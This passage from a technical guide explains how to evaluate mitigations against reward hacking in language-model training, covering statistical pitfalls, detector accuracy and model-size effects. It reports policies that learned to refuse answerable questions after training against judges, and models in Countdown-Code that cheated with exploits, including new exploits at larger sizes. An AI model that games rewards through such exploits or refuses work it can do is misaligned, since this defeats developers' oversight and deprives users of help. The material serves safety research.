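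Repeated measurements of the same prompt can make results look more precise than they are. If a judge scores 20 criteria per response and scores within a response have a correlation of 0.3, treating all the scores as independent understates the standard error by a factor of about 2.6. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, cites cases where the correct standard error was more than three times the usual one. Developers should average the scores for each prompt or use standard errors that account for the grouping.

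Testing several mitigations also increases the chance of a false success. If five ineffective mitigations are tested independently at the usual 5 percent significance level, at least one will appear to work about 23 percent of the time. Comparing every pair among five mitigations and a baseline would take 15 tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) analyzes all the models together and accounts for related questions. A simpler option is to compare each mitigation only with the baseline and require significance at 1 percent.

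*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two further safeguards that suit these tests. One compares two samples from the same model, which should show no effect. The other sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no meaningful change. If developers accept a loss of up to 1 point, a 95 percent interval from −0.4 to 0.6 supports the claim that a mitigation does no meaningful harm. An interval from −3 to 2.5 also includes zero but doesn't support that claim, because it includes losses greater than 1 point.

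### Breaking results down by category

An average score can hide a serious loss in one category, as when training against judges led policies to refuse a category of questions that the policies could answer. Developers should choose the categories before training and include enough prompts in each to detect such a loss. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for a category with 50 prompts and 2 points for one with 400.

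The accuracy of automatic detectors also varies by task category. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six language models on 5,021 responses, some of which contained reward hacking. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it rated a random hack as more suspicious than a random clean response about 96 percent of the time. But of the models tested on all the data, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on tasks with several rounds of tool use. Those tasks also differed from the rest in length and other ways, so tool use may not be the cause.

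A detector's false alarms can also hide a mitigation's effect. The best model wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of clean responses. If a similar detector caught 90 percent of hacks, a mitigation that reduced hacking from 1 percent of responses to zero would lower the measured hacking rate only from 4.4 to 3.5 percent. Developers need human labels for each category to estimate these errors and correct for them.

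### What small, synthetic tests can show

A synthetic setup can show whether a mitigation handles one known kind of error. If the mitigation fails there, developers have good reason to doubt it against similar errors in live training. Success is weaker evidence, because real judges can have several unknown biases, while each CHERRL run adds only one. CHERRL's clean score also comes from a language model, so it can't reveal that model's own mistakes. Before relying on a mitigation, developers need people or exact checks to assess randomly sampled responses from the planned training run.

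Most of the experiments described here used policies with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for larger ones. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so only after fine-tuning on examples of cheating. The larger model then cheated more often and used a different exploit, which a mitigation designed for the smaller model's exploit could have missed.

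Overoptimization doesn't consistently get better or worse with model size either. In the DPO experiments, larger models declined less, while in *Countdown-Code* several of the larger models cheated more after fine-tuning. Larger models may also find exploits that smaller ones can't carry out. Developers can test several sizes from the same model family to see whether a mitigation's benefit shrinks as models grow, but a steady trend doesn't rule out a new exploit in the full-sized model. The full-sized model's first run therefore needs its own checks of true reward, as well as checkpoints saved before any decline.
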